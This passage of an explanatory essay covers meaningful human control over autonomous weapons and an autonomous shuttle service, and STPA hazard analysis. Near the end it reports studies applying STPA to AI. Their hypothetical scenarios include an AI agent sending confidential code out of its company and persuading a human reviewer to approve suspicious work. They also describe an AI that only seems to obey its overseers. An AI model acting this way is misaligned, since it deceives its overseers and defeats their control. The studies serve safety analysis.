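Planning does not determine what a weapon does inside those limits. A weapon could stay within its permitted area and still fire on an ambulance, because nobody designed it to respond to the reasons for sparing one. Umbrello therefore adds tracking and tracing as design requirements. A commander with a kill switch and a live view of the weapon's status may still not understand why it behaves as it does. If only the designers understand this, only they have meaningful human control. Umbrello considers this standard stricter than requiring an operator, because a person's presence alone does not satisfy it.

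He then argues that planning and design depend on each other. Designers need planners to supply the intentions and legal limits the weapon should respond to, since they may otherwise build a machine that responds to the wrong reasons. Planners rely on designers for a weapon whose behaviour they can foresee when they choose it for a mission. Otherwise they have to choose among weapons they do not understand, and may choose unlawfully. Umbrello wants people who plan operations to join the design teams.

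If planners and designers both do their part, he concludes, greater autonomy need not reduce human control and may even increase it. For example, a shuttle that brakes by itself for a child serves the town's purposes better than one that waits five seconds for an operator to react. This gives people's wishes more influence over what happens, even though the operator does less.

The argument shows that autonomy and control are compatible under strict conditions, but not that any existing weapon meets them. The idea of a bound is also broad, since it covers both a weapon that planners release over one building for ten minutes and one that they release over a whole province for a month.

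### The pilot above the clouds

Umbrello takes his main example from Merel Ekelhof's *Moving beyond semantics on autonomous weapons* (2019), which describes a conventional air strike on a military compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives a briefing package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended weapons, a weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians, which is low if the attackers take certain precautions. It is night, with cloud and heavy rain.

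The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The pilot relies on the onboard systems and on the people who confirmed the target during planning, rather than looking for the target. Military and legal experts have already vetted the attack, and the weather rules out a new estimate of civilian harm. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot authorises the release, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite. Afterwards the pilot may be unable to see what the bombs hit, so ground forces may have to find out.

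Umbrello accepts that the pilot has little meaningful control, and concludes that people are wrong to look for it in the cockpit. In his view, the armed force exercises control as an organisation, through everyone who chose the target, estimated the harm and checked the law. A bleaker reading of the same facts is that the last person who can prevent the attack knows little about it, and the people who know more are no longer involved by then.

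A change in the facts would show which of the two readings is correct. Suppose three families take shelter in the compound an hour before the attack. If a surveillance team sees them and can reach the pilot, and the pilot is allowed to turn back, the organisation still controls the attack even though the pilot can see nothing through the cloud. If nobody is watching, or if the warning has to pass through an office that takes two hours to reply, the organisation controlled only the plan, not the attack. It is unclear from Umbrello's retelling which case applies. Before claiming that control is distributed, an armed force should be able to name the people who would learn of such a change and explain how they would stop the attack.

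*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the final report of the NATO Science and Technology Organization's HFM-330 group, provides terms for describing this disagreement. It classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by who exercises it (one person or several) and by whether it is direct or indirect. The pilot who authorises the release exercises individual control in real time, while the experts who vet the target jointly exercise prior control. An armed force can have a great deal of prior control over a strike and hardly any in real time, and saying that "humans are in control" conceals the difference.

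Prior control also depends on the attention people give to it. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which runs Anthropic's language model Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, at a pace inconceivable five years earlier. The planners on whom a pilot relies may now rely on a machine themselves. The article, which is a commentary and not a study of how officers checked the targets, urges allied governments to agree which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate such systems. Such automation exposes a weak point in Umbrello's argument, because he locates control in planning, parts of which armed forces can automate.

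### Demands for control over each attack

Umbrello admits that his argument works less well on the ground than in the air. An autonomous ground weapon would often have to adapt to changing situations inside its permitted area while keeping to its mission, so planning may not be enough. He proposes relying more on design, so that the machine responds to as many as possible of the reasons held by the commander on the spot or whoever supervises the mission. This is more a goal than a method, since engineers would still have to work out what those reasons are and show that the machine responds to them. Civilian ground systems such as shuttles face the same difficulty, because the streets around them change constantly.

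Supporters of a ban on fully autonomous weapons want more human control than planning can provide. According to *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (Van Diggelen, 2019), they argue that people should control individual attacks as well as overall operations, and that only a ban can guarantee this. The paper contrasts their position with the claim that battles have become too fast for human involvement. The families in the compound show why somebody might insist on control over each attack. Planners judge the facts as they were earlier, but whether an attack is justified depends on the facts when it happens.

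Umbrello's treatment of civilian deaths does not meet this concern. If an autonomous weapon killed more civilians than the planners had accepted, he would trace the failure back through its design and use, and ask whether its designers had made it as responsive as possible to the planners' intentions. If they had not, he holds that the weapon should never have been an option and that deploying it was unlawful. The inquiry may identify who is responsible, and the prospect of it may make designers more careful. But it begins after people have died, and a commander who could have called off the attack might have saved them.

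The air strike is a better reply. A human flew the aircraft and authorised the release, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover this strike, even though the pilot could not judge the individual attack. A ban therefore does not guarantee the control that its supporters want. That control is not worthless, though, and somebody who finds the strike troubling could ask for more of it over both kinds of weapon, such as another check of the target shortly before release and a reliable way to abort.

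Another objection is that Umbrello describes armed forces with lawyers, briefings and a working chain of command. Van Diggelen mentions a 2021 UN report suggesting that a drone in Libya's civil war may have chosen its targets entirely on its own. A force that releases weapons without careful planning lacks the limits Umbrello relies on. A ban might make such weapons harder to obtain, whereas better planning within NATO would not affect them. A force that ignores the laws of war might also ignore a ban, so the ban's value would depend largely on whether it restricted supply.

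Umbrello prefers restrictions on particular types of weapon, with different rules for ground, air and naval systems, although he concedes that narrow definitions encourage people to design around them. He also accepts that some convincing arguments against autonomous weapons, such as their effect on human dignity, have nothing to do with accountability. Evidence that a machine followed its designers' reasons exactly will not change the mind of someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill a person.

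### When nobody can intervene live

Some systems have to rely on prior control because nobody could supervise them in real time. Boardman and McNeish give the example of point defence, which protects a ship or base against incoming weapons and may have to respond faster than any person can. They mention proposals for prior control, including advance control directives and "work agreements" that people settle during mission planning. Commanders can also restrict a system to certain places, times and actions, set its responses to particular events, and state the conditions under which it must abort or switch itself off.

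Boardman and McNeish add that prior control is meaningful only if it accounts for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that may arise. This is difficult because even a simple instruction like "halt when the video link drops" can be wrong if the shuttle is on a level crossing or a passenger is having a heart attack. Ten circumstances that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to write a considered instruction for each. The engineers can instead choose a default that is acceptable in nearly all of them, write exceptions for the worst cases (leave the crossing, then halt), and keep the shuttles off any street where this isn't good enough. A default is fairly easy to find for a shuttle, because a stationary vehicle seldom hurts anyone. It is much harder to find for a point-defence system, which can get people killed by firing at an airliner or by holding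 fire against a missile.

How fast the relevant facts change determines how long a decision made in advance remains sound. If changes occur at random, at an average rate *r*, the chance that at least one has occurred in the time *t* since the last check is 1 − e^(−*rt*). If something relevant happens at a remote compound once in 30 days on average, the chance that the planners' information is out of date six hours after the last check is less than 1 per cent. On a street where something relevant happens every 20 minutes on average, the chance is 22 per cent after five minutes, and after six hours a change is almost certain. This helps to explain why Umbrello's argument suits fixed targets better than ground combat. It also suggests that the rate of change matters more than whether the weapon flies, because an aircraft hunting for moving vehicles faces the same problem as a robot in a street.

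By the same reasoning, the shuttle company can assign the slowest and fastest changes to design and those in between to live control. The school will stay where it is for years, so its speed cap can go into the software, with hours that the company adjusts each term. The street market moves from week to week, so a manager should enter the closures in the daily plan. A lorry can block the lane at any time, and an operator can deal with it in three minutes. If a child runs into the road, there may be less time than the five seconds an operator needs, so the design has to include automatic braking.

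Decisions made in advance can also give people time to intervene. While the operator reacts, a shuttle travels 40 metres at full speed but only 15 metres at 3 metres per second. At the lower speed, an operator who is watching therefore has a chance of stopping for a hazard 25 metres ahead. Lowering the speed on one difficult street may improve live control more than a better console would.

We cannot determine which decisions people ought to keep from timing alone. After a collision, software might be able to determine within a second that the shuttle is fit to continue, but the town may still want a person to decide. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons make a similar but much stronger claim about decisions to kill.

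### A grid for finding missing controls

After assigning the controls it has identified, a company can look for any it missed by using a framework that covers three layers of control before, during and after deployment. Boardman and McNeish credit the framework to Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum and describe it as perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature. The governance layer consists of laws, policies and the bodies that apply them. The sociotechnical layer consists of the people who work with the system, their training and their procedures. The technical layer consists of the machine and the engineering work on it. The framework originally concerned lethal autonomous weapons, but none of its categories is specific to them.

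"Before deployment" includes the design stage, but also operator training and planning for a particular use, which belong to the operational stage. Boardman and McNeish note that analysts can apply the framework to a system's whole life or to a single operation. For one day of shuttle service, "before" might mean the hour when a manager draws up the route plan. They also expect that engineers may sometimes have to redesign and retest a system in the field, so some design work may happen during deployment.

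The table below covers one hazard over the life of the shuttle fleet: a shuttle is moving towards a person and nobody can stop it in time.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The town's permit limits the speed and the number of shuttles per operator | A duty officer at the town hall can suspend the service at any hour | The town compares incidents and complaints with the permit and revises its terms |
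| Sociotechnical | The company trains operators to handle two emergencies at once | A shift supervisor withdraws shuttles when requests pile up | Operators and managers go through every late stop together |
| Technical | Engineers test the automatic brakes and programme a halt for a lost video link | The operator's console sends stop commands, and the software enforces the day's speed caps | Engineers replay the recordings, correct the software and test it again |

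Suppose the company's first draft has nothing under governance during deployment. The permit sets conditions and the town reviews them once a year, but no official has any duty while the shuttles are running. One Saturday evening, a football crowd spills onto the route. The operators can halt the shuttles one by one, but the permit office is closed until Monday, and the shift supervisor doesn't dare to suspend the service because the permit obliges the company to maintain it. The machines and the operators are all doing what they should, but nobody on duty has the authority to order a suspension. An analyst could have found this gap months earlier by asking why the cell was empty.

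The town could fill the cell by appointing a duty officer. Alternatively, it could state in the permit that the shift supervisor may suspend the service whenever safety requires it. The cell would then stay empty, because the town would have exercised its control in advance and left the decision during operation to someone in the sociotechnical layer. The company can leave cells blank, but it should record who does the work of each one.

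Boardman and McNeish suggest dividing the layers further where necessary, for instance by separating international law, national law and alliance policy. A single governance row could hide questions that NATO allies have not settled between them. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, considers two allies that operate the same autonomous targeting system but have different national thresholds for permitting a lethal action. According to Oktenli, NATO has largely managed to make the machines work together, but has not settled whose threshold applies or who is accountable when the allies disagree. Each ally could fill in its own governance row completely and still leave these questions open. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system.

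An entry in a cell does not prove that anyone has control. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system does in a relevant context, to deliberate and decide on suitable actions in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. This definition can serve as a test for each entry. It applies to everyone involved in the life cycle, including people who never operate the system.

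Shuttle operators can act because the stop button works, but they spend about half of each shift on requests and so may not be able to decide in time. The councillors who approve the permit have months to deliberate and the power to refuse, but they may be unable to foresee the effects if nobody has told them how the shuttles perform in heavy rain.

The grid also omits the links between its cells. If engineers learn from the recordings that the shuttles brake late for people in wheelchairs, they can correct the software. Until they do, the manager who plans the routes and the officials who set the speed limit need to know about the fault. The company should therefore note beside each finding who must receive it. It should also name the organisation responsible for each cell, or the supplier and the company may each assume the other is training the operators on a new version of the software.

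### Recommendations from NATO and the AutoPractices toolkit

The HFM-330 report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group concluded that meaningful human control is part of a complex sociotechnical system rather than a single feature, and that maintaining it takes continuous attention throughout the life cycle. The report identifies 17 potential methods and uses the bow-tie model of Flemisch and colleagues to show how they interact.

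Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, which summarises NATO's press release, adds that the methods range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. The group found no universal solution. It recommends a human-centred design process that involves stakeholders early, and hopes its methods will become the basis for further research. An engineer should therefore test any of the 17 methods in a particular system before relying on it to secure control.

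The AutoPractices toolkit is more specific about what to do at each stage. Developed with 49 participants from technical, military, legal and political fields, it divides the life cycle into nine stages, from the decisions that precede development to review and retirement. Of its 54 practices, 11 belong to the period before development begins, more than to any other stage, and only six belong to command and use in the field. The participants noticed that the project's definition of human agency seemed to focus on the moment of use, but most of their answers concerned earlier stages. This fits Umbrello's emphasis on planning and design, although a count of practices does not show how much each contributes.

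The AutoPractices Project recommends that, before development, decision-makers set objectives and limits, define the circumstances of use, and fix how long a system may run before somebody reviews or retests it. It recommends more human intervention where the risk is higher, through means such as checking the machine's outputs against other information, limiting the overall speed of decisions, and giving people a way to override the system or switch it off. Later practices include independent audits during testing, and the project warns against trusting vendors' claims too much. The toolkit also calls for feedback between people at different stages, continuous training, and policymakers' own concrete plans for applying the practices.

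These recommendations are based on the participants' experience, and the toolkit reports no trials comparing organisations that follow them with those that don't. It also assumes that people intend to act humanely and within the law. Its authors acknowledge that smaller organisations may lack the money or staff for many of the practices.

The AutoPractices Project also warns that some current practices appear to make people accept a diminished form of human agency in the use of force, though no one intends this. It cites earlier studies of air defence systems and of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack. The warning is awkward for advocates of prior control because air defence is their most familiar precedent. War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as acting without human intervention, but only within narrow conditions that a person has set in advance.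 Even if those conditions are well chosen, operators who seldom make decisions may lose the skill to notice when the conditions no longer fit.

The toolkit therefore asks decision-makers to consider, before development starts, whether routine use of a system could erode people's abilities. The shuttle company faces this question each time it moves a control from the operators into the software. If the shuttles handle every lost video link themselves, the operators will soon be out of practice at helping a shuttle they cannot see. The company must then either train them regularly to do this or plan the service assuming they cannot help.

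## Finding the ways in which control can fail

Before the shuttle company retrains its operators or plans without them, it has to know when an operator's command matters and how that command could go wrong. Engineers call the search for such dangers hazard analysis. Older methods look mainly for parts that break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based a newer method on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works as designed.

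### Accidents without a broken part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the system's components and works out how each could fail and what would follow. For a shuttle's brakes, one line might read "hydraulic line leaks, pressure drops, stopping distance doubles". In fault tree analysis, the engineer instead starts with an unwanted event, such as "shuttle hits pedestrian", and works down to the failures that could produce it. The tree joins failures with an AND if they must occur together to cause the event above them, and with an OR if any one of them is enough.

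An engineer who knows the probability of every failure at the bottom of the tree can calculate the probability of the event at the top. Suppose that the automatic brakes miss one person in 10,000, that the operator is busy with another shuttle half the time, and that an operator who is free always stops the shuttle. The probability of a collision is then 1/10,000 × 1/2, or one in 20,000 encounters. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the brakes miss people only in heavy rain, when several shuttles request help at once and the operator is busy 90 per cent of the time, the true figure is about one in 11,000. An analyst can add rain to the tree, but only after recognising that it affects both failures.

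In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson argues that such methods depend on conditions that modern systems often violate. Each part must behave the same alone as it does with the others, the parts must not form feedback loops, and examining their interactions in pairs must be enough. Failures must also be random for their probabilities to be meaningful, an assumption she holds is false for software and people. Electromechanical machines usually came close enough to meeting these conditions, but a control room with a queue of requests does not.

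The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody wrote them into the software requirements, perhaps because the software should not have been running at that point. The programmers had set it to start early to spread the load on the processor. Although the legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

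In another case, on the coast of Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing in the cars had failed, but whoever approved the device had apparently drawn the system boundary around the car and not thought of the ferry.

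Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce such a constraint. They can fail because a part breaks, so the model includes the older explanation of accidents. Leveson defines controls broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance, courts and a company's self-interest.

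### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step procedure for applying it. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out how each of those actions might come about.

The shuttle company wants to prevent two losses: death or injury (L1), and the loss of the transport service (L2). Its analysts begin with two hazards:

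- H1: a shuttle is moving towards a person and nobody can stop it in time (L1).
- H2: a shuttle is stationary where other traffic cannot avoid it, for example on a level crossing (L1, L2).

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe". The company could not tell from a hazard like "the shuttle drives unsafely" what it has to prevent. The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. H2 becomes "A shuttle must not stop where other traffic cannot avoid it." They can also add a constraint for when prevention fails: "If a shuttle does stop on the level crossing, the company must detect this and have the railway hold its trains." This second constraint requires the railway, which is outside the company, to act. The analysts would not have noticed that by examining the shuttle alone.

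In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. They usually start with a few boxes and add detail later. The table shows a simple version for the shuttles, with the highest level of control first.

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Town | Permit conditions, suspension of the service | Incident reports, complaints |
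| Company managers | Route plans, speed caps, number of shuttles per operator | Log of requests, reviews of near misses |
| Operator | "Stop" and "proceed" | Video, vehicle status, requests for help |
| Shuttle software | Braking, acceleration, steering | Camera and sensor readings, wheel speed |

The arrows in such a diagram show which commands people can give, not whether anyone obeys them. Analysts can already find gaps by checking whether each command has matching feedback. Here, the managers decide how many shuttles each operator supervises but get no feedback on how long requests wait for an answer, so they could overload the control room for months and find out only after a near miss.

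Every controller in the diagram needs a process model and a control algorithm to choose a command. The process model is the controller's representation of whatever it controls, and the control algorithm is the rule for choosing a command given that model. Thomas (2024) uses the lander to show how they interact. The rule to disable the engines after landing was sound, but the process model represented the spacecraft as being on the ground while it was still in the air. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation on STPA, accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect. A human controller's process model is their mental model, or set of beliefs about the machine and its surroundings.

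### Taking "stop" and "proceed" through four types of error

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. At this third step, the analysts combine each command with each type of error and look for circumstances that would make the result dangerous. They do not yet ask why an unsafe control action might happen or whether a safeguard exists.

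Both of the operator's commands stay in effect for some time. "Stop" holds a shuttle in place until the operator lifts the command. "Proceed", which the operator sends with the console's "continue" button, lets the shuttle pass an obstacle that its software would otherwise prevent it from passing.

| Type | "Stop" | "Proceed" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The operator does not send it when a shuttle is heading for a person and the automatic brakes have not reacted (H1) | The operator does not send it when a shuttle is waiting on the level crossing and a train is due (H2) |
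| Wrong in the circumstances | The operator sends it while the shuttle is on the level crossing (H2) | The operator sends it while somebody is directly in front of the shuttle (H1) |
| Mistimed | The operator sends it when the shuttle is already too close to a person to brake (H1) | The operator sends it before a fire crew has left the lane (H1) |
| Wrong duration | The operator lifts it while a child is still reaching under the shuttle for a ball (H1) | It remains in force after the shuttle has passed the lorry and reached a pedestrian beyond it (H1) |

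The table shows that neither command is safe in all circumstances, not even "stop". Duration matters only for commands that continue over time. If "proceed" were a single instruction to move forward two metres, the last cell in its column would be empty.

### From an unsafe command to a requirement

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. For example, the operator might send "proceed" while somebody is in front of the shuttle. In one scenario, the shuttle has stopped behind a lorry and requested help. The operator sees enough room beside the lorry and sends the command, but the delivery driver is crouching at the shuttle's front corner to pick up a parcel, below the camera's view.

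The operator believes that the shuttle will brake for anyone in its way, because it has done so on every journey she has watched. But for a few seconds after she presses "proceed", the shuttle does not brake for objects within half a metre, so that it can squeeze past the lorry. Her mental model, which is correct for ordinary driving, is wrong during those seconds.

The company could train operators to remember this exception, but they would have to recall it under pressure, perhaps weeks later. A better solution is to change the machine so that the belief becomes true: "While a proceed command is in force, the shuttle shall still brake for any person in its path." If the sensors cannot distinguish a crouching driver from a lorry's wheel at that distance, the engineers need a weaker requirement. They could limit the shuttle to walking pace and have the console show the area around its front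 corners before the button works.

A "stop" command can come too late because the operator's feedback is delayed. Suppose the mobile network is congested and video reaches the control room three seconds late, but still plays smoothly, so the operator can't tell it is delayed. A child steps into the road, the automatic brakes fail to react, and the operator takes the usual five seconds to notice the child and press the button. By then the shuttle has travelled 8 × (3 + 5) = 64 metres instead of 40, even though the camera works, the network delivers every image, and the operator is as fast as in training.

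The requirement is "The console shall show the age of the picture, and the shuttle shall slow down when the picture is older than a set limit." At 3 metres per second, the shuttle travels 24 metres in the same eight seconds. The limit depends on how quickly a stop command must take effect. To meet the requirement, the shuttle must measure how late its pictures arrive. It cannot do this alone, so the console must acknowledge each picture, and the analysts have to add that signal to the control structure.

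An operator's command may also fail even if it is correct and sent in time. For example, one operator sends "stop" while a colleague taking over the same shuttle sends "proceed". If the shuttle follows whichever command arrives last, it may pull away. The analysts could require that "stop" always overrides "proceed" until the person who sent "stop", or a supervisor, lifts it.

### The operator's beliefs and decisions

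Basic STPA describes people and computers in the same terms, so both fit easily in one diagram. But engineers can read a computer's control algorithm in its code, whereas how a person decides changes with workload and habit. An extension called Engineering for Humans therefore divides the operator's box in the diagram into smaller parts. Analysts ask how the person chose the command, what the person believed at the time, and how those beliefs formed. They separate beliefs about the machine's present state from beliefs about how it will behave and about its surroundings.

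In the case of the crouching driver, the operator was wrong about both the surroundings and the shuttle's behaviour. She would have waited if she had known about the driver, and she might have checked more carefully if she had known that the shuttle would not brake. The company therefore has two chances to prevent the accident, and attributing it to "inattention" would obscure both.

Leveson recounts how pilots' mistaken belief about their aircraft's behaviour contributed to the crash of a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

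Thomas (2020) models the pilot flying another airliner, which dropped below its glide path and struck a sea wall. The pilot raised the nose to slow the descent, but the automatic throttle did not activate and the engines stayed at idle. In the model, the pilot is a controller who commands pitch, roll and throttle based on beliefs about the aircraft. An analyst can then ask whether the pilot expected the automatic throttle to add power, and what in the cockpit might have supported that expectation.

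Beliefs about a system also depend on feedback that its designers may not know people use. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator did not show this. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and for longer than necessary. The best solution was to correct the simulator's software, rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

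Engineers can also find some of these problems using the older tradition. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply failure modes to the interactions between a person and a machine instead of to components. They draw two parallel decision loops, one for the person and one for the machine, and examine every point where the loops meet. They ask how accurate, biased and uncertain the machine's output is. They also ask whether the same input always gives the same output, how much a small change in input alters the output, and how performance declines near the limits of the design.

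Larwood and colleagues illustrate their approach with an invented AI system that advises air-traffic controllers on the order of landings. One failure mode is advice that takes the controller too long to understand. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the advice or follow it without understanding it. An analyst using STPA could find the same problem by asking why a landing instruction might come too late. But their diagram covers one controller and one machine, so it would not show that a manager had put too few controllers on the shift. Larwood and colleagues present their approach as an addition to established safety methods.

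### Three applications to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The company lets an AI agent do research on confidential code without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Mylius placed the company's staff and software inside the system boundary and the internet outside it, and covered only the period after deployment. From a list of 18 hazards, he selected the agent sending confidential data out of the company. He listed unsafe control actions throughout the control structure and wrote loss scenarios for four of them.

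In one scenario, a security team detects an attempt to take code but delays shutting the agent down because research managers want to finish urgent work and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve work that the reviewer would otherwise have found suspicious. This second scenario has both a technical cause (the design lets persuasive messages reach the reviewer) and a human one (the reviewer is open to persuasion).

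Other researchers had already outlined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for the same situation. Mylius reports that STPA made explicit several factors that this safety case would need to address, although the outline was not meant to be complete. He does not claim that only STPA could have identified them. He analysed a system on paper and did not give the same task to a team using another method, so the study shows that STPA can be applied to frontier AI, but not how much it adds. He recommends that companies begin with a pilot by one or two people and record the resources it uses and the new scenarios it produces.

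In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) set out to give other analysts a list of prompts. They considered the simplest arrangement, in which people oversee a running system that contains AI, and examined the controller, the commands, the controlled process and the feedback in turn. The resulting table has about twenty entries, which they call preliminary.

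Many of the entries concern mistaken beliefs. Overseers may overestimate what the AI can do and rely on it for a task beyond its abilities, or underestimate it and choose safeguards meant for a weaker system. The AI may also do what they want for reasons of its own, so that they believe it is obeying them until they change a command. Control can also fail because feedback comes too late. If the AI acts much faster than its overseers, they have to predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it, and their predictions of a complex system may be poor. People may also see that they ought to switch the AI off but refuse because their organisation has come to depend on it.

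To demonstrate the table, Barrett and colleagues invented an intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb threats in private chats. The agent's overseers check samples of both the conversations it has flagged and those it has not. If they miscalculate the error rate from these samples, they may correct the agent in the wrong direction. If approval of a correction takes too long, people planning attacks may have changed their coded language by then. The researchers found the table easy to use, but they had written it themselves. They did not compare it with other methods or consider systems with several interacting AI agents, and they included managers and regulators only as a source of safety rules.

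de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, drew a much wider boundary around a tool already in use. Caseworkers in a Dutch city use Avola, a program that applies written legal rules, to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city describes the tool in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people took part in the study: four from the municipality, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated a map of the system in workshops, and the researchers merged the six maps and completed the STPA themselves.

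Each group of participants added different things to the map. Municipal staff added the political bodies that commission and approve the tool. Civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked who had carried out the risk assessments. The ombudsman's staff contributed least and objected that the map showed the system's point of view, not the citizen's. One of them noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

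The researchers derived four loss scenarios that they could not have found from the register alone. In the first, Avola receives outdated data, the caseworker trusts its recommendation because the program merely "implements the law", and an eligible person loses benefits. In the other three, that person goes through the complaints procedure, the ombudsman's office and the courts. If the city handles complaints one at a time, nobody may notice that they share a cause. An ombudsman or a court may also lack the evidence to judge the tool. The city's own rights assessment included a question about how the city measured errors, and the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

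de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated fundamental rights, and their scenarios describe what could happen rather than what did. They did not involve welfare applicants or the tool's developers. Still, with the boundary around Avola and its caseworker alone, they would have found the mistaken decision but not the obstacles to correcting it.

### How STPA compares with older methods

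Leveson writes that in all the evaluations she knows of, STPA identified every cause that the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The handbook gives no numbers for this comparison, and she refers readers to presentations from MIT's own workshops for details.

The Electric Power Research Institute already knew of an incident in which the control system of a pump that forces cooling water into a nuclear reactor had misbehaved. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on STPA, describes a blind study that tested which of several methods could identify the accident. According to Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, no component had failed, and STPA identified the problem.

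The unsafe control action was a command to open a steam valve further when the turbine was already turning too fast. The listed causes included signals that enabled the controller too late or before there was a valid demand for the pump. These timing errors are easy to miss when analysts check only whether each part works.

A blind test is much better evidence than an analysis by people who already know the answer. But this was one incident, and Thomas, who reports the result, helped to develop the method. His slides do not show how many analysts took part, how long they needed or how many of their other suggestions were irrelevant. Those figures matter because a longer list of possible causes is more likely to contain the real one. The excerpt of the analysis on his slides also includes failed sensors, corrupted signals and the possible presence of steam instead of water.

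Ossi Teikari reviewed fault trees, FMEA, STPA and hazard and operability studies for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014 and found that experience with STPA had been very positive. In some systems, it had revealed faults that the traditional methods missed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has considered using STPA to simplify its guidance on digital control systems. However, the participants who knew other methods had already encountered those methods' limitations, so they may have been ready to prefer an alternative.

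Mylius reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of one service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that the method can be worth the engineers' time, although it does not show whether they would have found fewer defects with FMEA. The shuttle company could compare the two methods by giving two teams the same documents, withholding last year's near misses, and counting how many each team predicts per hour of work and how many false leads it produces.

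### Different analysts, long lists and missing probabilities

Critics object that the results of STPA depend on who does the analysis, and the published studies offer some support for this. Mylius uses four types of unsafe control action, for instance, while de Troya and colleagues list nine, including commands of the wrong strength and commands to the wrong recipient. Mylius also counts a false report from a human reviewer as an unsafe control action, whereas another analyst might treat it as faulty feedback that causes one.

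*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing loss scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps. A fixed form should make two analysts more consistent if they start from the same control structure, but it will help less if one of them has left the town out of the diagram. The Dutch workshops suggest a better answer to that problem, which is to have people with different jobs draw the map and to treat their disagreements as information.

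A more practical problem is the number of results. A fleet with twelve commands has 12 × 4 = 48 combinations to examine. If each combination yields three unsafe control actions, and each of these has three scenarios, the engineers have 432 scenarios and no indication of where to start. Leveson and Thomas say that every result can be traced back to a loss, so engineers can rank the results by the importance of the losses. Mylius suggests writing scenarios only for the unsafe control actions that could cause a priority loss. VTT's 2023 report on STPA includes a section on prioritising the results. Ranking by loss is useful when the losses differ greatly in importance, as the loss of confidential code and the loss of reputation might for an AI company. It helps little with the shuttles, because most of their scenarios can end in death or injury.

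The company could shorten the list further if it knew which scenarios were likely, but STPA does not produce probabilities. Its defenders answer that a precise number can be worse than none. Leveson cites an aircraft battery manufacturer that predicted one case of venting cells in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. If the aircraft flew 10,000 hours in that time, the expected number of cases at the predicted rate would be 0.001, and the chance of two or more would be about 0.001²/2, or one in two million. A wrong prediction is a far more likely explanation than bad luck. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be most appropriate for new and severe risks with little data.

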